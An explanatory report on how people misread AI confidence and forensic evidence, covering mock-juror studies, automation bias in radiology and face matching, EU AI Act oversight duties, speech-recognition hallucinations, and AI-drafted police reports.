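In a voice case, jurors may hear the recordings and compare them by ear. Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2025), in *The effects of expert conclusions and additional forensic evidence on listener evaluations*, examine how an expert's conclusion affects such listeners. The team's project uses a game set in a "jury of the future", described in *Order effects in pairwise voice similarity and sameness evaluations* (Kettig, Hughes and Llamas, 2026). Its 1,505 players heard pairs of recordings of about ten seconds each, one of telephone quality and one like a police interview. For each pair, they rated how similar the voices were, how typical the offender's voice was and whether both recordings had the same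 speaker. In the final round, some players also saw an expert's conclusion, given either as a phrase from "limited" to "very strong" or as a ratio of 10, 1,000 or 100,000. Others saw a different kind of additional evidence.

According to the University of York's research summary *Jury service*, listeners who received expert or other evidence were more likely to judge two voices to be the same, whether or not they were. If an expert's conclusion changes what jurors think they hear, they may count it twice, once as the expert's evidence and again as what they heard themselves. People's own listening was also less reliable than specialist software in the study. They were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the software.

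The order of the rounds makes the size of the effect uncertain. Kettig and colleagues found that players became more likely to answer "same speaker" as the game went on, even for pairs with different speakers. The 301 people who did the task as a plain questionnaire did not show this drift. Because the extra evidence came only in the last round, some of the increase may be due to drift. However, the drift was strongest in the first round, so it may not explain the whole increase.

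### Which results apply to AI reports

Readers of AI reports are likely to show the weak-evidence effect, because it depends heavily on wording. An investigator who reads "weak support for another prisoner having made the call" could take it as a sign that the PIN's owner was speaking. The experiments suggest that giving the number would prevent many of these mistakes.

The risk of accepting the prosecutor's fallacy is probably even greater with AI. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the task itself may have caused the high rates in the statement-judging experiments, but people face a similar task when they read a language model's summary of a voice report. If the summary changes "if the suspect spoke" to "that the suspect spoke", the wording will look familiar and most readers will probably not notice the change. A developer can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to copy the original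 sentence into the summary unchanged.

If people do respond the same way to all likelihood ratios below about 100, this would be a bigger problem for voice software than for DNA analysis, because short and noisy recordings mostly produce modest ratios. An investigator might treat alerts with ratios of 5 and 55 as equivalent, and the developer's work to distinguish them would be wasted.

We can be much less sure that readers of AI reports will underweight strong evidence. Jurors gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoeprint, so underweighting depends on how much people trust the source. People who trust software more than a shoeprint examiner may discount its evidence less, or believe it too readily. Experiments with AI advice can show this more directly.

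Investigators also differ from mock jurors in experience. A mock juror sees one case and never learns the answer, while an investigator may handle hundreds of alerts and could learn how often the alerts are right if someone records how each case turned out. But investigators often work alone, and the 17 papers all tested individuals, so in that respect the results may fit an investigator better than a jury, whose members can correct one another.

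An AI system could also do the multiplication that the experiments left to the reader. The investigator would enter how many people could have made the call, and the software would combine that number with the likelihood ratio and show the resulting probability. None of the papers in the review tested such a tool, and the disappointing results with printed charts are a reason to test it before relying on it. As in the island example, the probability would depend heavily on the number of possible callers, so a careless entry could mislead the investigator.

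## How users and overseers misread an AI system's confidence

Mock jurors usually gave an expert's figure too little weight, whereas people tend to give a language model's answer too much. Often the answer comes with a fluent explanation but no figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge such answers by showing 122 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, along with the model's usual explanation. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

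The models' internal uncertainty signals separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants, who did not see those signals, scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some answers had a long explanation, some a short one and some none. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A developer who adds explanations to help users check answers may only make users trust the answers more.

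Steyvers and colleagues then kept only people's responses to answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So users can make some use of a model's uncertainty if the wording reflects it, although small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those beginning "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time.

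### Accepting confident errors

Radiologists sometimes accept wrong advice even when they can examine the image themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

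Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers and 20 cases. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

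A reviewer may read an image correctly and still act on an AI system's incorrect risk estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw AI estimates of breast cancer risk. When they categorized a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. A test of human oversight therefore needs to record reviewers' decisions as well as their readings of the image.

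Displaying a percentage with an AI system's verdict does not necessarily help people catch its errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 75 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Every pair came with an algorithm's verdict, and half of the verdicts included a similarity percentage. The percentages raised overall accuracy by about one point, but they helped only when the verdict was right.

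Those percentages were also easy to misread. The software labeled two faces a match only if their similarity was at least 60%, so it would label a pair with 55% similarity a mismatch. A reader who took 55% as the probability of a match would think the number contradicted the label.

Confident errors may also be hard to catch because they look convincing to people too. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces without the algorithm's decision. Some pairs showed different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm would wrongly match. Reviewers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that occurred only at a loose security setting, but over 20% of those that got through a much stricter one. The stricter setting produces fewer errors, but the remaining ones are the pairs that look most alike.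 The researchers chose the hardest pairs at each level, so typical errors may be easier to catch, but real reviewers usually see the algorithm's decision, which may sway them.

Experts can sometimes work well with AI even when its confidence figures are poor. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert players and 16 AI agents in a question-answering competition. Mixed teams did better than either the humans or the AI alone. But when a human and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance at showing whether it was right. Developers should therefore test confidence separately on disagreements, when a reviewer most needs it.

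### Ignoring correct advice that sounds unsure

Hedging can reduce undeserved trust, but it can also make people reject good advice. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly. For two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers included a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but", depending on the group.

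The group with first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. Their accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without any AI did at least as well as any group, with 74.2% right. The estimates below show how often people gave the correct answer, depending on whether the AI was right:

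| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers in a group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI was right, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 94.8% of the time if it did not hedge and 83.1% of the time if it did, so some people abandoned correct advice. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy less, from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%.

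Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. First-person hedges lower people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and raise it by 8.4 points when the AI is wrong. On average, the hedges would raise accuracy by 2.7 points if the AI is right half the time, but lower it by about 2 points if the AI is right 90% of the time. This may help explain why, in earlier work described by *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy. Hedges help more if the system uses them mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

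Users' confidence in their own judgment also affects whether they accept an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people solving visual puzzles disagreed with an AI. They switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own, but 35.9% of the time when they were most sure. An AI's hedge is therefore likely to have little effect on an investigator who is already certain who is speaking.

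More detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model, found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less. The extra detail may have reassured people that someone had already checked the answer.

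### Growing used to warnings

Users may stop paying attention to warnings if most turn out to be unnecessary, as in the invented prison example. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens with AI confidence. Kim and colleagues' participants each saw only about four hedged answers, too few to show this effect. But frequent first-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

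People also grow used to a system being right. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first received only correct advice, along with feedback on their own answers. They came to rely on the advice more and made more mistakes when it was later wrong. An overseer who has approved a thousand correct transcripts may be less likely to notice an incorrect one.

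People may be taking general warnings about synthetic speech too far. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 listeners. They recognised 71.2% of fake recordings, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 study, but accepted only 64.1% of real recordings as genuine, down from 72.7%. Müller concludes that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. The comparison does not show why, though publicity about deepfakes is a plausible cause.

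Labels may not solve this problem. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that sounded synthetic. Labels describing where a recording came from had no overall effect on accuracy, and people detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from labels. An organisation that relies on warnings could check whether staff still respond to them by occasionally including recordings of known origin among those they review.

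### What overconfidence and underconfidence do

A system can be equally accurate but lead people to very different decisions, depending on how confident it sounds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups:

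| AI's average stated confidence | Share of its advice that people adopted | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People accepted more wrong advice from an overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from an underconfident one. Only 26% of those working with the overconfident AI and 29% of those working with the underconfident AI noticed the problem.

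In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. But they lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final decisions were not significantly better.

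In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) got much better results from feedback. They told 200 people that an AI was judging which colour had the most dots in a brief animation. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could only use the AI's stated confidence to guess whether it was right. Participants learned the outcome after each of 50 rounds. The accuracy of their guesses rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one.

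When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, people found the pattern much harder to learn, and 44% of participants failed to learn it.

The dot task made learning unusually easy. Participants had no useful judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's, and someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged 97% of the AI's answers as right or wrong. Participants also found out immediately whether the AI was right. A prison investigator may never find out who was speaking, so feedback would require someone to confirm a sample of cases by other means.

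Telling users how accurate an AI system is may not help them. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people's acceptance of AI answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Kokje and colleagues told people that a face-matching algorithm was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no clear difference in how well they did. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

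### Setting a threshold for action

Even a perfectly calibrated percentage is not enough for an overseer to decide what to do. *Is a score enough?* points out that two radiologists given the same AI score may disagree about whether to order a biopsy. An organisation can avoid this inconsistency by setting a threshold based on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Let p be the probability that a problem exists. The overseer should act when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

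p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for following up an alert is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. An investigator should therefore follow up an alert that gives a 23% probability that someone other than the PIN's owner is calling, even though the caller is still more likely to be the owner.

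The threshold depends on the action the investigator is considering. Replaying a call takes a few minutes, so a threshold of 10% may be reasonable. Taking away an innocent prisoner's phone access does much more harm. If that harm is nine times as bad as missing a case, the threshold for taking away access is 90%.

An overconfident system can shift the effective threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the software is "95% sure" that the PIN's owner is speaking. The 5% probability that it is someone else falls below the 10% threshold, so the investigator doesn't check the call. But if such answers are right only 80% of the time, the real probability is 20% and the investigator should have checked.

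Ignoring 100 of these calls would miss 20 cases, which is as bad as 180 false alarms. Checking all 100 would produce only 80 false alarms. The investigator has applied the rule correctly and is unlikely to discover the mistake, because nobody checks the calls that appear confident. The organisation would have to check a random sample of those calls to find it.

In the dot experiment, the best cut-off for accepting the AI's answer was a stated confidence of 50% in the standard version, 75% when the AI was overconfident and 25% when it was underconfident. A developer who recalibrates the system after an update should therefore review any threshold that users have learned to apply.

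### Showing every confidence, flagging doubt or abstaining

Showing a confidence figure for every answer gives the overseer the most information. In *Why not both?* (2023), AI assistance mainly helped people when they were unsure and the model was confident. A system that showed only low confidence figures would omit the high ones, which matter most in those cases. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which confidence information did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

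Flagging only doubtful answers saves users' attention, but they may assume that unflagged answers are correct. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen impersonal hedges on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. However, the hedges were placed at random. Users of a system whose flags were usually reliable would have more reason to trust an unflagged answer.

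Letting users decide when to see advice has not clearly helped. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 80 people an algorithm's verdict automatically for half of the face pairs and only on request for the rest. People requested it 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. They followed the verdict more when they had asked for it.

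A system can also abstain from answering. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but their results allow a rough comparison of hedging with abstaining. People without the AI's answer did 12.7 points better than people who saw a first-person hedge when the AI was wrong, and 11.3 points worse when it was right. On these figures, withholding doubtful answers is better if fewer than about 53% of them are right. This is only an illustration, because people who see an AI abstain may behave differently from people who never had an AI, and nearly all the people without an AI in the study searched the internet.

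Abstaining works less well if users then rely on a judgment even less accurate than the software's. Most listeners in Basu and colleagues' study were less accurate than the software when they compared voices by ear. If voice software abstains, it should explain that the recording does not support a conclusion and suggest looking for other evidence.

Human review can also reduce accuracy in face matching. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which an accurate algorithm improved people's performance. But people overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors, so they performed worse with the algorithm than it did alone.

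When an overseer has other evidence, the system should probably show calibrated confidence for every answer and highlight cases that cross the threshold based on the consequences of errors. The system should abstain when a recording was made under conditions the developer didn't test. Developers would still need to test this combination with users, since none of these experiments did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

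The EU AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including certain kinds of biometric identification, some police work and sorting emergency calls. Software like Corti's would probably fall under these rules.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them.

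Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation took effect. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

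Neither article requires a system to display a confidence percentage. Making overseers aware that they may rely on AI too much is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels. As its title indicates, people rely on automation more when short of time. Requiring two reviewers may also achieve little if both are in a hurry and see the software's result before examining the evidence.

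## Reporting the words on an unclear recording

Reading a transcript of an unclear recording can change what a reviewer hears in it. Psychologists call this priming, which means hearing or seeing what one has been led to expect. Listening to the recording is therefore a weaker check on the transcript than looking at the photographs is on an algorithm's comparison of two faces.

A transcript is the transcriber's opinion of what someone said, even though it looks like a record. Fraser and Loakes (2020) explain in *Acoustic injustice* that speech is a continuous stream of sound with no gaps between words. Words that are clear in a recorded conversation are often unintelligible when played alone. Listeners use context to fill in what is missing without noticing, which is why they hear "recognise speech" and not "wreck a nice beach". Someone who mishears a recording cannot check by asking again,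 as they could in a conversation.

Australian courts treat transcripts of unclear covert recordings as help for the jury, not as evidence. The transcripts are usually written by detectives on the case, who count in law as "ad hoc experts" because they have played the audio many times. Defence lawyers can dispute the wording, and the judge may also listen to the recording. The judge then tells jurors to rely on what they hear and use the transcript only as an aid. All these safeguards depend on people checking whether they can hear the transcript's words in the recording.

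### What a transcript does to listeners

Helen Fraser, an Australian linguist, has tested those safeguards with a recording from a murder trial. The defendant had made a pact with the killer, and the outcome depended on what they had agreed. Fraser explains that a pact to commit the murder would make the defendant equally guilty, while a pact to conceal it would be a much less serious crime. The detective's transcript included the words "at the start we made a pact", which later research showed to be wrong.

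In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) played people an excerpt from an unclear recording, first without a transcript and then with the police transcript and alternatives. In one experiment, the listeners knew nothing about the case. In the other, they first read a background story, so they knew the context as jurors always do, and many more of them accepted the police wording.

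For her next experiment, Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, made up a phrase, "Adelaide bank account", that loosely fitted some syllables elsewhere on the recording. Online, 76 native English speakers listened to one minute of audio as often as they liked and typed what they heard. Almost all of them typed "money" in one section, but they agreed on little else. Fraser then asked 37 of them to find the made-up phrase and the other 39 to find the police phrase. Afterwards they could try transcribing again, and most did:

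| Phrase | Typed in full before anyone suggested it | Found where expected after the suggestion | Typed in full there afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 | 24 of 30 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 | 7 of 31 |

The made-up phrase also affected how people heard other parts of the recording. In the section where the detective had heard "pact", only 2 of the 76 people typed "bank" at first, but 11 of the 30 who tried again after listening for the Adelaide phrase typed it.

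Pressure to find the phrase may explain part of the result but not all of it, because both groups had the same instruction and most people looking for the police phrase did not find it. More people found the made-up phrase because it fitted the sound better. A wrong transcript is therefore most dangerous when it roughly matches the audio, and speech-recognition software is built to produce text that matches.

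Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, studied how confident listeners were, using an emergency call from New Zealand in which David Bain reported finding his family dead. Before Bain's retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer was mistaken. The court had the four seconds cut from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

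Fifty students listened to the passage three times. None of them heard "I shot the prick" the first time, when they had no suggestion. Half then received that phrase followed by a more plausible one, "I can't breathe", and the other half received the same phrases in the opposite order. In both groups, about half accepted "I shot the prick" once it was suggested. In the group that received it first, nearly all who accepted it said they were confident. All but one of them changed their minds when they received "I can't breathe".

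The question asked only whether the man "might have said" the words, so a cautious person could answer yes without hearing them clearly. That makes the figure of one half uncertain, but it does not explain why people were confident in an answer they dropped minutes later. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, 2011), which reported an earlier experiment with the same call, concluded that a warning from the judge was unlikely to overcome the effect.

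Given these results, checking the text against the audio is a weak safeguard when the reader sees the text first. About half of listeners confirmed the wrong phrase "I shot the prick", so even if listeners confirmed every correct phrase they were shown, a confirmation would be only twice as likely for a correct phrase as for that wrong one (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). For "Adelaide bank account" the ratio is 1, so a confirmation doesn't help distinguish it from a correct phrase. These recordings were very poor, and people would reject most wrong words on a clear line, but there would also be less need to check.

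The detective's transcript can also lead a court to count the same evidence twice. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that police usually get such wordings from what they know about the case. The jurors learn those facts from witnesses, then "hear" them again on the recording and treat the recording as independent support.

### How speech recognition fills gaps

Software can make the detective's mistake even when it has no information about the case. Like the audio-language models described earlier, many speech recognisers produce one token at a time and choose likely words when the sound is poor. Each invented word then makes the next one more probable, so the transcript is fluent.

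In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination as a grounding failure, in which the sound no longer adequately guides the transcript. They tested two speech recognisers by bypassing parts of the encoder, which turns sound into numbers. Bypassing a middle part changed little, but bypassing the last part changed the transcript of nearly every recording. The experiment shows where the link between sound and text can break, but not why it breaks on ordinary recordings.

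*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke and colleagues, drew attention to the problem by examining OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper. According to the summary in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), about 1% of transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

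### Error and invention rates in 2025 and 2026

Recordings without speech give the clearest test, because any words in the transcript must be invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper* cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version tested produced text for all 4,421 speech-free clips, while a version adapted by other developers did so for 8.5%. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of files containing only noise. The paper's own system, trained to detect when the signal is uncertain, did so for 4.5%. These results show that the problem persists and that training can reduce it, but the tests used different sounds and settings, so the figures do not show a trend.

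Invented text is harder to count when someone is speaking. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) had people check seven speech recognisers' transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of the clips had invented text. These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Many inventions were harmless fillers such as "okay" or "thank you". But for every recogniser, a language model graded more than a quarter of the inventions as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker had said. Some inventions appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost entirely correct.

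Telephone speech is closer to a prison call. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two audio-language models on two speech collections. The models rarely invented text on VoxPopuli, but the rate of invented text reached 20% on CALLHOME, a noisier collection of telephone calls.

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

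word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, applied it to 27 British police body-camera recordings, 118 minutes in all. They also measured how often each system named the wrong type of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public, and how often it reported an event that the recording did not support:

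| System | Word error rate | Utterances with the wrong speaker, or missed | Reported events without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The word error rate of 5.7% excludes passages that the study's human transcribers found unintelligible, which is where software is most likely to invent words and readers are least able to notice. The rate also counts each wrong word equally, however much it changes the meaning, so "fight" for "site" counts the same as "a" for "the". It doesn't measure whether the transcript names the right speaker, so a transcript with every word correct can still attribute a threat to the wrong person.

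Most of the recordings came from news outlets, so they are not typical of police footage. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) measured a word error rate of 32% for a Whisper-based system on another set of body-camera audio, but the test covered only 484 spoken words. Cleaning up the sound first, a common response to a bad recording, increased the errors.

### Confidence scores for single words

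A recogniser can give each word a confidence score, usually by combining the probabilities of its tokens. An interface can then highlight the words with low scores. This highlighting would be useful if the wrong words reliably had low scores.

Words that the software leaves out have no score. In the 484-word test, they accounted for 46 of the 157 errors. If the software drops "not" from "I did not see him", every remaining word may still have a high score.

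Invented words can also get high confidence scores, because each word's probability depends on the words before it. Once the software has written "thank", "you" is highly probable whatever is on the recording. Barański and colleagues tried to detect inventions by using a language model to measure how improbable the text was, but the AUROC was at most 0.62. Their best detector for Whisper large-v3 used the recogniser's internal activity instead. It found 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and 53.9% of its warnings were correct.

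Whisper's own software uses two confidence measures to filter its output, the average token probability and an estimate of whether anyone is speaking. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) applied the default thresholds for both and still found that large-v3 invented text on 87% of test clips without speech.

Comparing several recognisers is another way to find doubtful passages, and Barański and colleagues chose their difficult clips this way. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because different recognisers can invent the same words. All seven recognisers invented thirteen of the same words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay".

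### Police reports drafted from body cameras

Some police forces now use software that transcribes recordings and drafts the officer's report. FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* describes a draft from Heber City in which an officer turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The story spread widely in January 2026, although Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* dates FOX 13's original article to 19 December 2025.

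The incident may have happened somewhere else. According to the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's police chief told the city council in late October about a similar report from the West Jordan police. In that version, the television was showing something like *Harry Potter*. It is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same incident.

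Any officer would delete the frog from the draft, but a tired officer might miss a more plausible error. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a threat that nobody at the scene made. Axon's Draft One, one of the programs that Heber City tried, has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors, which the officer must remove before continuing. Heber City had this setting turned off. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County considered it essential, but the software saved less time with it on, and the office decided not to keep using the software. An officer who removes a planted error also may not have checked the plausible sentences around it.

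Readers of the finished report may be unable to tell which words came from the software. Draft One does not keep its first draft, and the digital-rights group EFF objects that the record therefore cannot show whether the officer or the AI made a mistake. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) describes an Arizona case from November 2026 in which a state trooper's report on a suspected drunk driver ended with a note that AI had helped to write it. Because the judge could not tell whether AI had written the allegations, he could not determine whether there was probable cause and released the man, though the case may still go ahead. One allegation was that the driver's breath smelled of alcohol, which no camera can record. A reader needs to know whether the trooper supplied that detail or the software added it because such reports often contain it. Later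 that month, Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reported that county prosecutors had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use.

The Arizona force requires troopers to check each draft against the footage. Unlike an investigator, a trooper was at the scene and can also compare the draft with memory. But a Utah defence lawyer quoted by the Park Record warns that reading the draft may change that memory. Supervisors who review the report also read the text first. It would be safer for the officer to dictate a short account before opening the draft, and for the force to keep both.

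### Keeping the audio

A transcript can't be checked against a recording that no longer exists. In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned about this problem in family court cases, where social workers' notes can help decide whether a child stays with their parents. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that some of the tools social workers use delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Some also use language models to fill in gaps when the sound is poor or there are long silences. JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, said this builds in a risk of invention "as a design choice".

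Lefley cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found an AI-written summary that wrongly reported that someone had expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court saw such a summary after the audio was gone, a parent who had never made the statement could not prove it, and a parent who had made it could also deny it. Police and prosecutors in England and Wales already stress keeping the original audio in their joint procedure for using AI transcription. Storing recordings of family visits reduces privacy, but deleting the audio after a tool has guessed at missing words removes the only way to correct its guesses.

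### Four ways to show a doubtful phrase

The phone call from the beginning, "I saw him at the site", shows how the choice of format matters. The sound favoured "site" by three to one, but the investigator's mention of an assault still left "fight" 75% probable. The software could present the phrase in any of these ways:

| Format | What the investigator sees |
|---|---|
| Unintelligible | "I saw him at the (unintelligible)" |
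| Rival readings with weights | "I saw him at the (site or fight). The sound is about 3 times more probable if he said 'site'." |
| Coloured word | "I saw him at the fight", with "fight" in orange |
| Text withheld | "One word at 0:14 is unclear. Play the recording and type what you hear before opening the transcript." |

Marking the word unintelligible avoids suggesting anything, but it discards the evidence for "site" and protects readers only until someone else suggests a word. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, 19 of the 50 students heard no words at first, but only seven still said so after the first suggestion. Software can leave out difficult passages automatically. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) kept only utterances that a recogniser was likely to transcribe well. This brought the word error rate below 20%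 when people had divided up the recording and below 30% when software had. The test did not measure the effect on readers.

Listing rival readings preserves more of the evidence than choosing one, but their weights can mislead. If the software printed its final probabilities, it would show "fight 75%, site 25%", although the sound favors "site". An investigator who already knows about the alleged assault needs to know how strongly the sound alone supports each word, and the developer would have to test the software's estimates of this on recordings with known words. The list should also allow for another word or no word at all.

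Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment partly tests this format. Offering a rival phrase did not stop students from accepting a false one. About half accepted "I shot the prick", even though most of their group had just accepted "I can't breathe". The false phrase also made students less willing to accept the plausible one. Of those who received "I can't breathe" first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who received it second. But the students saw one phrase at a time, without weights, so a weighted list might work better.

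Colouring uncertain words is the easiest format to add but probably the weakest for a disputed phrase, because the reader still sees "fight" and may then hear it. At 75% confidence, the word might not be coloured at all, depending on the threshold. In the language model experiment described earlier, showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the model more. That is another reason for caution, although the participants were not reading transcripts.

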